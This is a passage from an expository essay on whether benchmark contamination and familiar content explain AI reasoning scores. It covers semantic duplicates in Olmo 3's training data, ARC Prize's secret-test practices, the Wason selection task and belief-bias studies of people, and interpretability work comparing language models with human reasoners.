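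These gains of 10 to 11 points are large enough to change the ranking of models on a leaderboard, but they may not be typical. The rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, which people post constantly, and the researchers applied it to murder mysteries that had no duplicates in the data they searched. Because they duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, one training example in twenty was a murder mystery. Part of Olmo 3's gain arose because the uncontaminated version's score on the unseen mysteries fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth pass and the tenth.

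The evidence that the gains are shallow is even weaker. Before the extra training, Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may be too hard to detect a real improvement in detective work. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, so there was little reason to expect better logic to raise the score. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

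Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on the related test by nearly 12 points. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic barely raised any score, and one mixture of rewordings lowered the ZebraLogic score. So the claim that *semantic* duplicates produce shallow gains depends almost entirely on MuSR and its weak control. In the experiment at realistic rates, Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

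Another control compared duplicates with passages on similar subjects. Training on the passages closest to the MuSR mysteries barely changed the model's score, which suggests that similar subject matter is not enough to raise it. But those passages were not very close, since none had a similarity score much above 0.4.

The evidence that near-copies are common in Olmo 3's data and that standard filters miss them is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much the near-copies inflate scores.

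### Rare wording and common structure

For everyday problems, this means that a tester can't establish novelty by writing a question nobody has written before. But it is hard to say whether advice about opening a door with a tray of drinks is a semantic duplicate of the shopping bags problem. Two programming exercises are equivalent if the same program solves both, which a computer can check. The obvious answer with the tray is to put it down or ask someone to get the door, while with the bags it is to put one down and reach for the key. Someone who had learned the first answer would very likely manage the second, but so would anyone who had learned that hands can hold only so much. If every lesson that is enough to solve a problem counts as contamination, then so does general knowledge of this kind.

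A search would also miss much of the useful text. The judges compared tasks with other tasks, but everyday knowledge often appears in passages that contain no task, such as a complaint about having to put the shopping down to find the keys. No filter would remove that complaint, and few judges would call it a copy of a test question.

Among the CodeForces problems, the easier ones were more likely to have duplicates. Everyday problems are also easy, but the same pattern may not hold for them, because teachers and students write down easy programming exercises for practice, and people don't need to practise everyday tasks such as getting in through the front door. Reporting bias could make everyday problems rarer in text than exercises of similar difficulty, but no search has measured whether it does.

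The search of Olmo 3 was possible because its developers published the training data. The companies behind the strongest models don't, so outsiders can only argue that a problem is absent from their data. They can point to the problem's date, its secrecy or the way it was made, but each of these arguments has a drawback.

### Secret items

A tester who never publishes the questions prevents people from copying them into training data. But the tester still has to show them to the model, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question.

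The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has built its procedures around this difficulty. It tests AI systems on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles meant to be new to the solver. The foundation publishes some of the puzzles and sends others, which it calls semi-private, to companies' models over the internet. The companies must agree not to retain the questions, but the foundation still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", so it releases a new version roughly every year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, because a narrowing gap can mean that models have been exposed to the semi-private ones.

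In June 2026, these procedures conflicted with the terms for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, from 9 June, the company kept everything users sent to its most capable models, and everything those models wrote back, for 30 days. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

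In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that it keeps exchanges because serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, and can't be detected if each exchange is deleted immediately. The company also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. If so, the puzzles would have been stored for a month and never used for training. But ARC Prize had no way to check this, and a secret test set loses much of its value when its owner can't verify that it has stayed out of training data.

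Anthropic changed its data retention policy within three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that customers had objected and that the company was preparing a system that would let them store the records themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. Under Anthropic's later terms, the default retention period for its strongest models is still at least 30 days.

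ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 89.2% on the second. It has no score for Fable 5 on the third version, though it has one for the newer Fable 5.2. It doesn't give the terms of these tests, but ARC Prize's policy requires a zero-retention agreement, so ARC Prize presumably obtained one.

ARC Prize avoids the problem in its annual competition by running entries offline on a fully private set of puzzles. This gives much better protection, but it excludes any model that its developer won't hand over, including most of the strongest ones. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on the second version of the benchmark rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

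Developers can know what kind of problems a test contains even if the problems themselves are kept perfectly secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 400 public training puzzles meant to show solvers the format and the basic knowledge they need. A developer can make thousands more in the same style without seeing any of the secret ones.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of the third version became public. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, on the news site The Decoder, reports that the model scored 30.2%, when the previous record was 7.8%. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined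 rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thought this pattern fitted training on similar puzzles, though his test couldn't show what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Ning later agreed that the model had made some broader gains. Newer models score far higher than 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private puzzles with only minimal supporting software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same dispute would arise over any of these models, because a secret item can still be a semantic duplicate of a public one.

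Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking its questions. If the Winograd sentences had been private, outside researchers could not have discovered that word association solves some of them. A private set of everyday problems could contain just as many bad questions, and only the people who wrote it could notice them.

### New items and regenerated items

A problem first written in April cannot be in the training data of a model that finished training in March. This is the simplest argument that a model has not met a problem, and it works even when the training data is secret. But testers have to keep writing new problems, because later models may have trained on the old ones. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) note in *SYNTHWORLDS* that hand-made test sets are expensive and need continual updates. Their example is ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark that included maths questions ChatGPT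 got wrong at the time. Later research suggested that newer models may have memorised many of the answers.

Old tests also stay in use after the reason for trusting them no longer holds. MuSiQue, a benchmark from 2021, was meant to have questions that models couldn't answer without reading an accompanying text. Gu and colleagues report that a version of Llama 3.3 now scores over 26% without the text, on a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers. Replacing the questions for each generation of models solves this, but then a higher score next year could mean either a better model or easier questions.

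A problem also isn't new just because it was written recently. A tester might write one about a man carrying two shopping bags through a door, but people were already doing that before the problem was written.

Regenerating items takes less work. A tester keeps the structure of a problem and has a program change the names, setting or numbers, often by filling in a template. If a model has memorised "put down the left-hand bag" as the answer to one question, that answer won't help when the next question is about a suitcase and a lift button.

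The MuSR experiment shows how limited this protection is. Spiesberger and colleagues kept the logic of each mystery and generated a new story around it. Training on the new stories helped a model about as much as training on exact copies. If a developer has trained on one version of a test, a regenerated version may therefore measure little that is new.

Regenerating a problem can also make its answer wrong. If a rucksack replaces the shopping bags, for example, both of the man's hands are free. A program that swaps one kind of luggage for another won't detect that the answer has changed, so somebody has to read every version. Regeneration then saves much less work, unless the template is rigid enough to prevent such errors. Gu and colleagues complain that rigid templates produce text such as "The job of David is a farmer", which is unlike the situations the tests are supposed to represent.

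### Invented worlds

Gu and colleagues propose hiding the facts instead. Their system, SynthWorlds, takes a network of real facts and writes two sets of documents about it, one with the real names and one with invented names. In the second set, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Everything else stays the same, including the sentence structure.

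Each question then exists in two versions. One asks who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. A model may simply remember that Reynolds comes from Vancouver and that the city's name comes from George Vancouver. The other version asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, and no amount of reading about real actors will help. Gu and colleagues call the difference in performance the knowledge advantage gap:

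$$KA = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

Without the documents, the model should score close to zero in the invented world, so the gap between its scores in the two worlds measures what it remembers about the real one. With them, it could in principle do equally well in both, because the text contains every fact it needs. Gu and colleagues found that access to the documents improved performance in both worlds and sometimes narrowed the gap, but never closed it.

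This design addresses a weakness in tests that use only unfamiliar material. When a model fails such a test, the steps may be too hard for it, or it may lack knowledge that it usually relies on. Matched versions have equally hard steps, so a difference in scores points to knowledge. That difference still doesn't show that the model skipped the reasoning when the names were real, because familiar names may make a chain of facts easier to follow, as they do for people.

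The method takes more work than changing a few words, since a program has to rename thousands of people and places consistently and then write whole documents about them. A more basic limitation for everyday problems is that SynthWorlds keeps common sense intact by design, so hospitals in the invented world still have doctors. Everyday tacit problems depend on this kind of knowledge. Renaming the man at the door Caleb Ardent would not change the problem, because he would still have two full hands and a key in his back pocket.

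A tester could go further and change how doors or hands work. People would then lose the experience that made the problem easy and have to suppress old habits, as in the tests that renumbered the items in a Python list. A milder option is to invent one object, such as a lock that opens only while someone presses a pedal six feet away, and change nothing else. No model can have read about that lock. But the question has to explain how it works, and the solver no longer has to notice any requirement that the tester explains.

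## When people solve familiar problems, do they reason or remember?

In the early 1970s, psychologists found that people did much better on a logic puzzle when it was about something familiar, such as stamps on letters. The familiar subject might have helped them reason, or they might just have remembered what usually goes wrong in such situations. To find out which, some researchers later wrote puzzles about invented customs that no participant could have encountered, long before anyone gave such puzzles to language models.

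### Four cards and a rule

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle, now called the selection task, in 1966. An experimenter puts four cards on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

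The right cards are A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't cover consonants. Neither can the 2, since even numbers may have anything on the back.

Most people choose the A and the 2, or the A alone. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite early results in which 46% chose A and 2, 33% chose only A, and 4% chose the right pair. They also pooled results from 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants in all. On average, 89% chose the card corresponding to A, 62% the one corresponding to 2, 25% the one corresponding to 7, and 16% the one corresponding to K.

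The error is hard to correct. In a 1969 experiment, Wason questioned people about their choices and, if hints failed, turned over the card corresponding to the 7 to show that it broke the rule. By the end, only 42% chose the right pair.

### Stamps, beer and the memory explanation

People did much better in 1972, when Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Legrenzi replaced the letters and numbers with a rule that sealed envelopes needed a more expensive stamp. The benefit seemed to depend on having lived with such a rule. Britain once had one, and Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a 1981 study by Golding in which the postal version helped older British people but not younger ones. When Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida also tried a postal rule, only 4% of their participants chose the right cards, according to *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989).

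This is a content effect, a change in how well people reason that is caused by what a problem is about while its logical form stays the same. Griggs and Cox (1982) produced a large one with a rule their participants did know, that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. The magazine Nautilus reports that they asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. About 75% chose the right cards.

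| Vowel rule | Drinking rule | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drinking beer | Yes, the drinker may be too young |
| K | Drinking Coke | No, anyone may drink Coke |
| 2 | 25 years old | No, this person may drink anything |
| 7 | 16 years old | Yes, the drink may be beer |

Griggs and Cox attributed the improvement to memory cueing. On this account, people do better when a problem reminds them of past experience with its subject, including a time someone broke the rule. Someone who remembers a sixteen-year-old sneaking a beer knows whom to check and doesn't need to work through the rule.

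The same explanation might account for why a rule about travel, such as always going to one city by train and to another by car, helped students in London but had little or no effect on students in Plymouth. Griggs and Cox suggested that the Londoners were more likely to have made the journeys both ways, but called this speculation. Since nobody had asked the students where they had been, the suggestion shows how easily the memory account can fit a result after the fact.

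Cox and Griggs also tested a rule that people wearing blue must be over 20. Only 25% got the problem right when it came first, but people did substantially better when it came after the drinking rule. Solving the drinking problem did not help people with an abstract version, so they had probably adapted a remembered answer to a similar-looking case rather than learned the logic.

### A reason in place of a memory

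Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, argued that people also have general knowledge of how permission works. They used a postal rule and an immigration rule under which a form marked "ENTERING" had to list cholera on the other side. Each participant got one rule with an explanation and the other without. The explanation for the postal rule was that the post office wanted more profit from personal mail, which people nearly always seal. With an explanation, 85% to 90% of participants chose the right cards. Without one, 55% to 60% did.

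Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993) describe a pragmatic reasoning schema as a set of rules for a class of goals that keeps recurring. The schema for permission contains four:

1. Anyone who takes the action must meet the precondition.
2. Anyone who doesn't take the action need not meet it.
3. Anyone who has met the precondition may take the action.
4. Anyone who hasn't met it must not take the action.

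A person using this schema checks the cards of people who take the action and people who haven't met the precondition. These are the right cards, although the schema is about permission, not "if" in general. *Pragmatic Reasoning with a Point of View* (Holyoak and Cheng, 1995) cites evidence that children as young as nine can solve the full task when the rule is about a permission or a duty.

In a second experiment, Cheng and Holyoak removed the subject matter. They asked participants to imagine an authority checking that anyone who takes "action A" has first satisfied "precondition P". On this version, 61% chose the right cards, compared with 19% on a rule about letters and numbers.

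Cosmides objected that neither experiment ruled out memory. An explanation about the post office's profits could remind someone of the last time postage went up. Participants in the first experiment could also go back and change their answers, so the rule with an explanation may have helped them with the other one. And everyone has plenty of experience with preconditions, even when they are labeled P in a puzzle. She also noticed that the rule was stated twice, in different words, in the permission version, but only once in the version about letters and numbers. Some of the difference between 61% and 19% may therefore have come from clearer wording.

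### Customs nobody could remember

Cosmides, who thought that evolution had given people a special ability to detect cheats, wrote rules for imaginary cultures, so that no participant could remember anyone breaking them. She put one rule, that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face, into two different stories. In one story, cassava root was a privilege that men had to earn, and the tattoo showed who had earned it. In the other, tattooed men lived in a different place from other men and perhaps ate whatever was available there.

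She tested 24 Harvard undergraduates in each of her first two experiments. In the second, she turned the privilege into a private bargain, in which one person offered to give another some cassava root for getting a tattoo.

| Type of rule | Right cards, experiment 1 | Right cards, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, about a privilege or bargain | 75% | 71% |
| Invented, with no privilege or bargain | 21% | 25% |
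| Familiar, about travel | 46% | 38% |
| Letters and numbers | 25% | 29% |

This is strong evidence that memory cueing is not the full explanation. People did better on a rule about an invented privilege than on one about ordinary travel, and about as well as Griggs and Cox's participants had done on the drinking rule. They may still have drawn on a lifetime of experience with privileges and bargains. Cosmides acknowledged that her experiments did not test whether the ability was innate or learned.

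Two further experiments reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Formal logic requires checking the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava, because only a tattooed man who doesn't eat it would break the rule. One of 48 participants chose that pair. In the two experiments, 67% and 75% chose the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava, the two who might have been cheating.

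Most of these answers are wrong by formal logic. But the story had made cassava a privilege, so participants sensibly took the reversed rule to mean that tattooed men *may* eat it. In light of this result, the 75% who earlier chose the logically correct cards were probably looking for cheats rather than applying logic. Only the reversed rule could show this, because in the original version both methods led to the same cards.

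Cosmides then tried to separate cheating from permission. She gave Stanford students the rule that anyone assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. When the story made Grover High the better school and living in Grover City a burden, 75% chose the right cards. When the rule helped officials decide how many teachers each school needed, 30% did. A similar comparison using the imaginary cultures gave 80% and 45%. If the permission schema were enough to explain the results, the two scores in each pair should have been about equal.

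However, the story about the better school also suggested that someone might have cheated on purpose, while the other school story suggested only a careless mistake. Suspicion could make people search harder for violations, whatever schema they use. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that some rules help people even though nobody is exchanging anything. Whether their own immigration rule involves an exchange depends on how the term is defined. Cosmides counted it as one because travellers must endure a painful injection to enter the country, but a traveller could just as well see the injection as a sensible precaution.

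The dispute went on for a long time, and the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* describes twenty years of work that it claims rules out every alternative explanation its researchers know of. But both sides agreed that people could solve the task without remembering the particular custom.

### Why turning over the 2 can be sensible

Oaksford and Chater questioned whether the usual answer to the original puzzle was a mistake. They compared the puzzle to finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could ask someone who has eaten tripe how they feel, or ask someone who feels sick what they ate. Asking everyone who feels well whether they ate tripe would usually be a waste of time, because hardly anyone eats it.

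They assumed that people weigh two hypotheses, that the rule holds and that the two things are unconnected. Uncertainty about which is true is

$$I = -\sum_i P(H_i)\,\log_2 P(H_i)$$

This equals 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A card's value is how much turning it over reduces *I*, averaged over what might be on the back.

Suppose that one person in ten eats tripe, and that one in ten of the people who avoid it feels sick anyway. The first column of figures below gives the value, in bits, of questioning each person. The second column gives the values if both proportions are one half.

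| Person to question | Matching card | Both one in ten | Both a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Has not eaten tripe | K | 0 | 0 |

When tripe and sickness are rare, the order of these values matches the order in which people choose the cards. Oaksford and Chater argued that most things we form such rules about are rare, and that people bring this expectation to the puzzle. When the things in the rule are common, the 7 becomes far more useful than the 2.

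Kris Kirby's experiments support this. In one, the rule applied either to cards showing a 0 or to cards showing any number from 1 to 1,000, so the "if" part was either very rarely or almost always true. The proportion choosing the card that corresponds to the 7 rose from 49% in the first case to 73% in the second. An older experiment by Johnson-Laird and Wason also fits. They told people that a set contained fifteen black shapes and fifteen white ones, then asked them to test whether all the triangles were black. Everyone asked to see all fifteen white shapes, the only ones that could prove the claim false.

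The weak point is the expectation of rarity, because vowels and even numbers are not rare. Participants must therefore be applying a habit from elsewhere to a puzzle it doesn't suit. Other psychologists objected to the mathematics. One of them, Donald Laming, argued that a correct analysis of this kind agrees with logic after all. *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) answers these critics, partly by modifying the model, and a later review, *Optimal data selection*, defends a revised version as the best account of the task.

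### Testing a rule and enforcing one

Ken Manktelow and David Over pointed out that people test whether a rule is true in the vowel puzzle, but check whether anyone is breaking a rule in the drinking puzzle. A teenager with a beer breaks the drinking law but doesn't prove that there is no such law. Changing the subject from vowels to beer therefore also changed the task, so Oaksford and Chater used a separate model for rules that people enforce, in which people choose the cards most likely to reveal the violation they care about.

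The violation people look for depends on their role. Suppose the rule is that inoculated travellers may enter a country. An immigration official would look for people entering without an inoculation, while a traveller would worry about being inoculated and turned away. Manktelow and Over, and later Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, found that people chose the opposite pair of cards when given the other role. A memory of one typical violation would not easily produce both answers.

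Kirby varied the drinking problem by adding younger people. With no special instructions, 86% of participants checked the 19-year-old, 76% a 12-year-old and 71% a 4-year-old. When he warned them that they could lose their job for bothering an innocent customer, the figures fell to 81%, 47% and 39%. Logic requires checking all three, since any of them could be drinking beer. People who skip the 4-year-old are still using the facts of the case, including that small children in bars seldom order beer.

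### When beliefs replace the argument

Familiar content can also mislead people. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. One argument was that no nutritional things are inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but most people find the conclusion hard to believe.

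Another argument went that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

Across three experiments, people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
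|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call this belief bias. Logic still influenced participants, who accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns. But validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by only 18 when it was believable. People may examine an argument only when they doubt its conclusion, and otherwise accept it.

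Measuring how much people rely on logic and how much on belief requires arguments in which the two lead to different answers. On a test made up entirely of valid arguments with believable conclusions, people would have scored 89%, and the test's designers might have concluded that people reason well. But someone who ignored the premises and answered from general knowledge would have done just as well.

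### Separating the explanations

A familiar subject can help people because they remember a case, recognise a general pattern such as permission, or understand the question better. On the drinking rule, all three would lead people to check the beer and the 16-year-old, so more correct answers to that problem would not show which of them helped.

People have no memory of an unfamiliar problem to draw on, even when it has the same structure as a familiar one. The cassava rule was unfamiliar, and most people still chose the right cards. A version that kept the words but removed the privilege then showed that the words alone were not enough to produce this result.

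It is harder to tell whether people are applying a general pattern or just understanding the question better, because a story that makes eating cassava a privilege also makes it obvious what would violate the rule. All of Cosmides's problems told people to look for violations, which reduces this difficulty, but participants could still have understood the rules differently. A tester could ask them to describe something that would break the rule before they choose any cards. People who describe it correctly and then choose the wrong cards have probably not misread the rule.

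The same method works for everyday problems. Someone who says that a man with two shopping bags should put one down to get his key may be remembering what they do at their own front door. A tester could ask instead about a stagehand who is holding up scenery with a rope in each hand and needs to reach a switch. Few people have ever done this. Someone who hasn't, but suggests tying one of the ropes to something, is not remembering a time they did it, though they may be applying a general lesson about freeing a hand that they learned at the front door.

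## Do language models depend on content as people do, and does it count against them?

When people are asked which cards to turn over to check a rule, they usually choose correctly if the rule is about drinking and incorrectly if it is about vowels. They also tend to accept bad arguments when they already believe the conclusion. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have the same weaknesses. That wouldn't prove that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, as some critics would claim, because the same argument would imply that people don't reason either.

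### Three logic tasks for people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues made an early large comparison of people and language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; journal version 2024). They tested 985 people in Britain and five language models. They wrote new items because the classic ones appear in articles and course materials that the models may have trained on.

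In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The options were that seas are smaller than puddles, which follows, and that seas are bigger than puddles, which is true but doesn't follow. Both people and models did well, and absurd content had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

Judging short arguments was harder. If all students read and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays. Nor does it follow that some students are professors if all students read and some people who read are professors. People accept the argument about essays much more readily. Both people and all five models were more accurate on valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. The answers of two models, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, depended more on whether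 the conclusion was believable than on whether it followed.

On Wason's card puzzle, everyone had to pick exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules, such as one about passengers and passports, but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally beat the people. They too did better on realistic rules, although for two models the advantage was only marginally significant.

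People and models were more alike in which problems were hard for them than in which mistakes they made on this puzzle. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less often but more often picked a card that the rule doesn't cover, like the K in Wason's original puzzle.

These models answered immediately, and the newest dates from 2023. Belief bias has since become small in the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) measured how much more accurate 14 models were when belief favored the right answer than when it favored the wrong one. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, reaching 46.9 among the weaker models and staying under 2 in the strongest.

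The card puzzle still produces large gaps. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) compared rules about obligations, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled, with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, got 100% and 98.8% of the obligation problems right, but only 70% and 60% of the arbitrary ones. Some of this gap may come from the task rather than the subject matter, because the model has to check whether people are obeying the rule about gloves but whether the rule about letters is true. Manktelow and Over pointed out the same difference in the experiments on people.

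### How a model confuses "valid" with "true"

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten models for the cause of belief bias. They used 1,280 arguments about familiar categories. One valid argument with a false conclusion says that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. They measured the content effect as

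$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

*A* is the accuracy on each kind of argument, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A model would score 0 if it ignored whether the conclusion was true and 1 if it judged only by that. The table gives the accuracy of two models when they answered immediately and when they worked step by step.

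| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| **Content effect** | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

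The same formula gives 0.47 for the people in the 1983 experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard. Those experiments used different arguments, so the comparison is rough, but these two models were probably less biased than people even when they answered immediately.

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered. They averaged this activity, much as Lepori and colleagues did for impossible events, to find a direction that separates arguments the model called valid from those it called invalid. They found a direction for "true" in the same way, by having the model judge single statements such as "Some dogs are cats".

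The directions for validity and truth had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64. Two control directions, one of them for whether a request was harmless, had similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. Validity and truth are called entangled in these models because the models represent them in overlapping ways, even though they are logically separate properties.

The overlap also affects behaviour. When the researchers added the "true" direction to a model's activity while it judged an argument, the model often changed its verdict from invalid to valid. Adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger where the overlap was greater.

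The researchers then tried to separate validity from truth. They took each model's average activity while judging arguments, subtracted its average activity while judging single statements, and added one and a half times the difference at one layer of the network. This reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, without making either model less accurate. The researchers picked the layer where this worked best, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the models had no information about validity apart from truth.

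Working step by step reduced the content effect. The models were much less likely to confuse "valid" with "true" in their answers, though their representations of the two overlapped no less than before. Bertolazzi and colleagues can't yet explain why.

They suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. Hardly anyone writes a valid argument that some dogs are cats. If they are right, the problem is related to reporting bias, because the text rarely contains the examples a model would need to tell the two properties apart.

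### Soup, stoves and stew

Syllogisms are far from everyday life, and people often need training to do them well. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin-Madison adapted the templates of an earlier test to write 433 short two-choice questions about ordinary causes and effects. They tested 46 models and 142 people, who answered 55 questions each.

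When soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but people and models often still choose "warmer". Yet when people are told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and are asked where the soup was, they usually answer that it was on the table. They seem to know that soup on the table cools, but often fail to use that knowledge when asked how the soup's temperature will change.

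People averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The much smaller Gemma 4 12B scored only 61%, but its answers matched people's best. It mostly did worse on the same kinds of question as people did (a correlation of 0.89 across 22 kinds).

Careless participants could have produced the low human score, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group, of either 70 or 49 people (they give both figures). Later in the session, they repeated the questions that each person had missed. Missing a question the first time was associated with about 3.8 times the odds of missing it again, and people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers, so they were not just guessing.

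But a retest can't rule out that people understood the question differently than intended. When a story mentions that Ali turns on a stove, a reader may assume the stove has something to do with the soup, because people don't usually mention irrelevant details. Someone who pictures Ali heating the soup will do so again an hour later, and will be able to justify the answer.

A follow-up experiment makes this explanation more likely. When the soup was changed to coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it was changed to stew. If people had simply found the problem hard, some should have got it right by luck. Their near-unanimous "wrong" answer suggests that they read the story the same way. People drink coffee at a table while somebody uses the stove for something else, but they heat stew on a stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge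 that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely answer.

Their questions about directions are harder to misread. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. People scored 64% on questions about distant places like Chicago and 58% on questions about nearby things like paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map, on which north stays fixed, while a painting brings to mind a room. If so, people should have done better with nearby things than with distant ones when the questions used "in front of" and "behind", but they scored 67% for nearby things and 75% for distant ones. The subject matter affected people's scores, but the map and room explanation doesn't fit all of the results.

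### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers can switch off a language model's small components one by one to find out which of them produced an answer. They can't do this to a volunteer's brain, though they can briefly disrupt a region of it with magnetic pulses. Studdiford and Lupyan worked with a model's attention heads, which number in the hundreds or more and carry information from one word to another.

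They made two kinds of change to each question. One altered the relation that decides the answer, such as putting the painting south of Ali instead of north. The other altered something irrelevant, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They ran the model on the changed question, copied the activity of a single head into a run on the original question, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They classed a head as abstraction-sensitive if it shifted the preference more when the relation changed, and as content-sensitive if it did so more when only the object changed.

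The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted which questions people would get wrong better than the activity of the abstraction-sensitive heads did. As the content-sensitive heads were switched off, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the fifteen models that best matched people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people probably do too.

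This is good evidence about where the resemblance comes from, but weaker evidence about how the models get questions right. Content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, so switching them off disrupts the later layers too. Doing so reduced the models' accuracy as well as their resemblance to people, and a badly damaged model would stop resembling people whatever its heads had been doing.

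The inference from models to people is even weaker, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, especially when one learned from the other's writing. For example, a pupil who copies a neighbour's homework gets the same wrong answers without making the same errors of reasoning.

The strongest models also resembled people less, because they avoided many human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan note that they can't inspect the best models and so can't tell whether those models rely more on abstract structure. Some similarities remain. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning for the questions that people more often got wrong, although it got most of the questions right. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on a set of logic problems, more capable models had a higher share of errors that matched known human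 fallacies.

### When the textbook answer is the odd one

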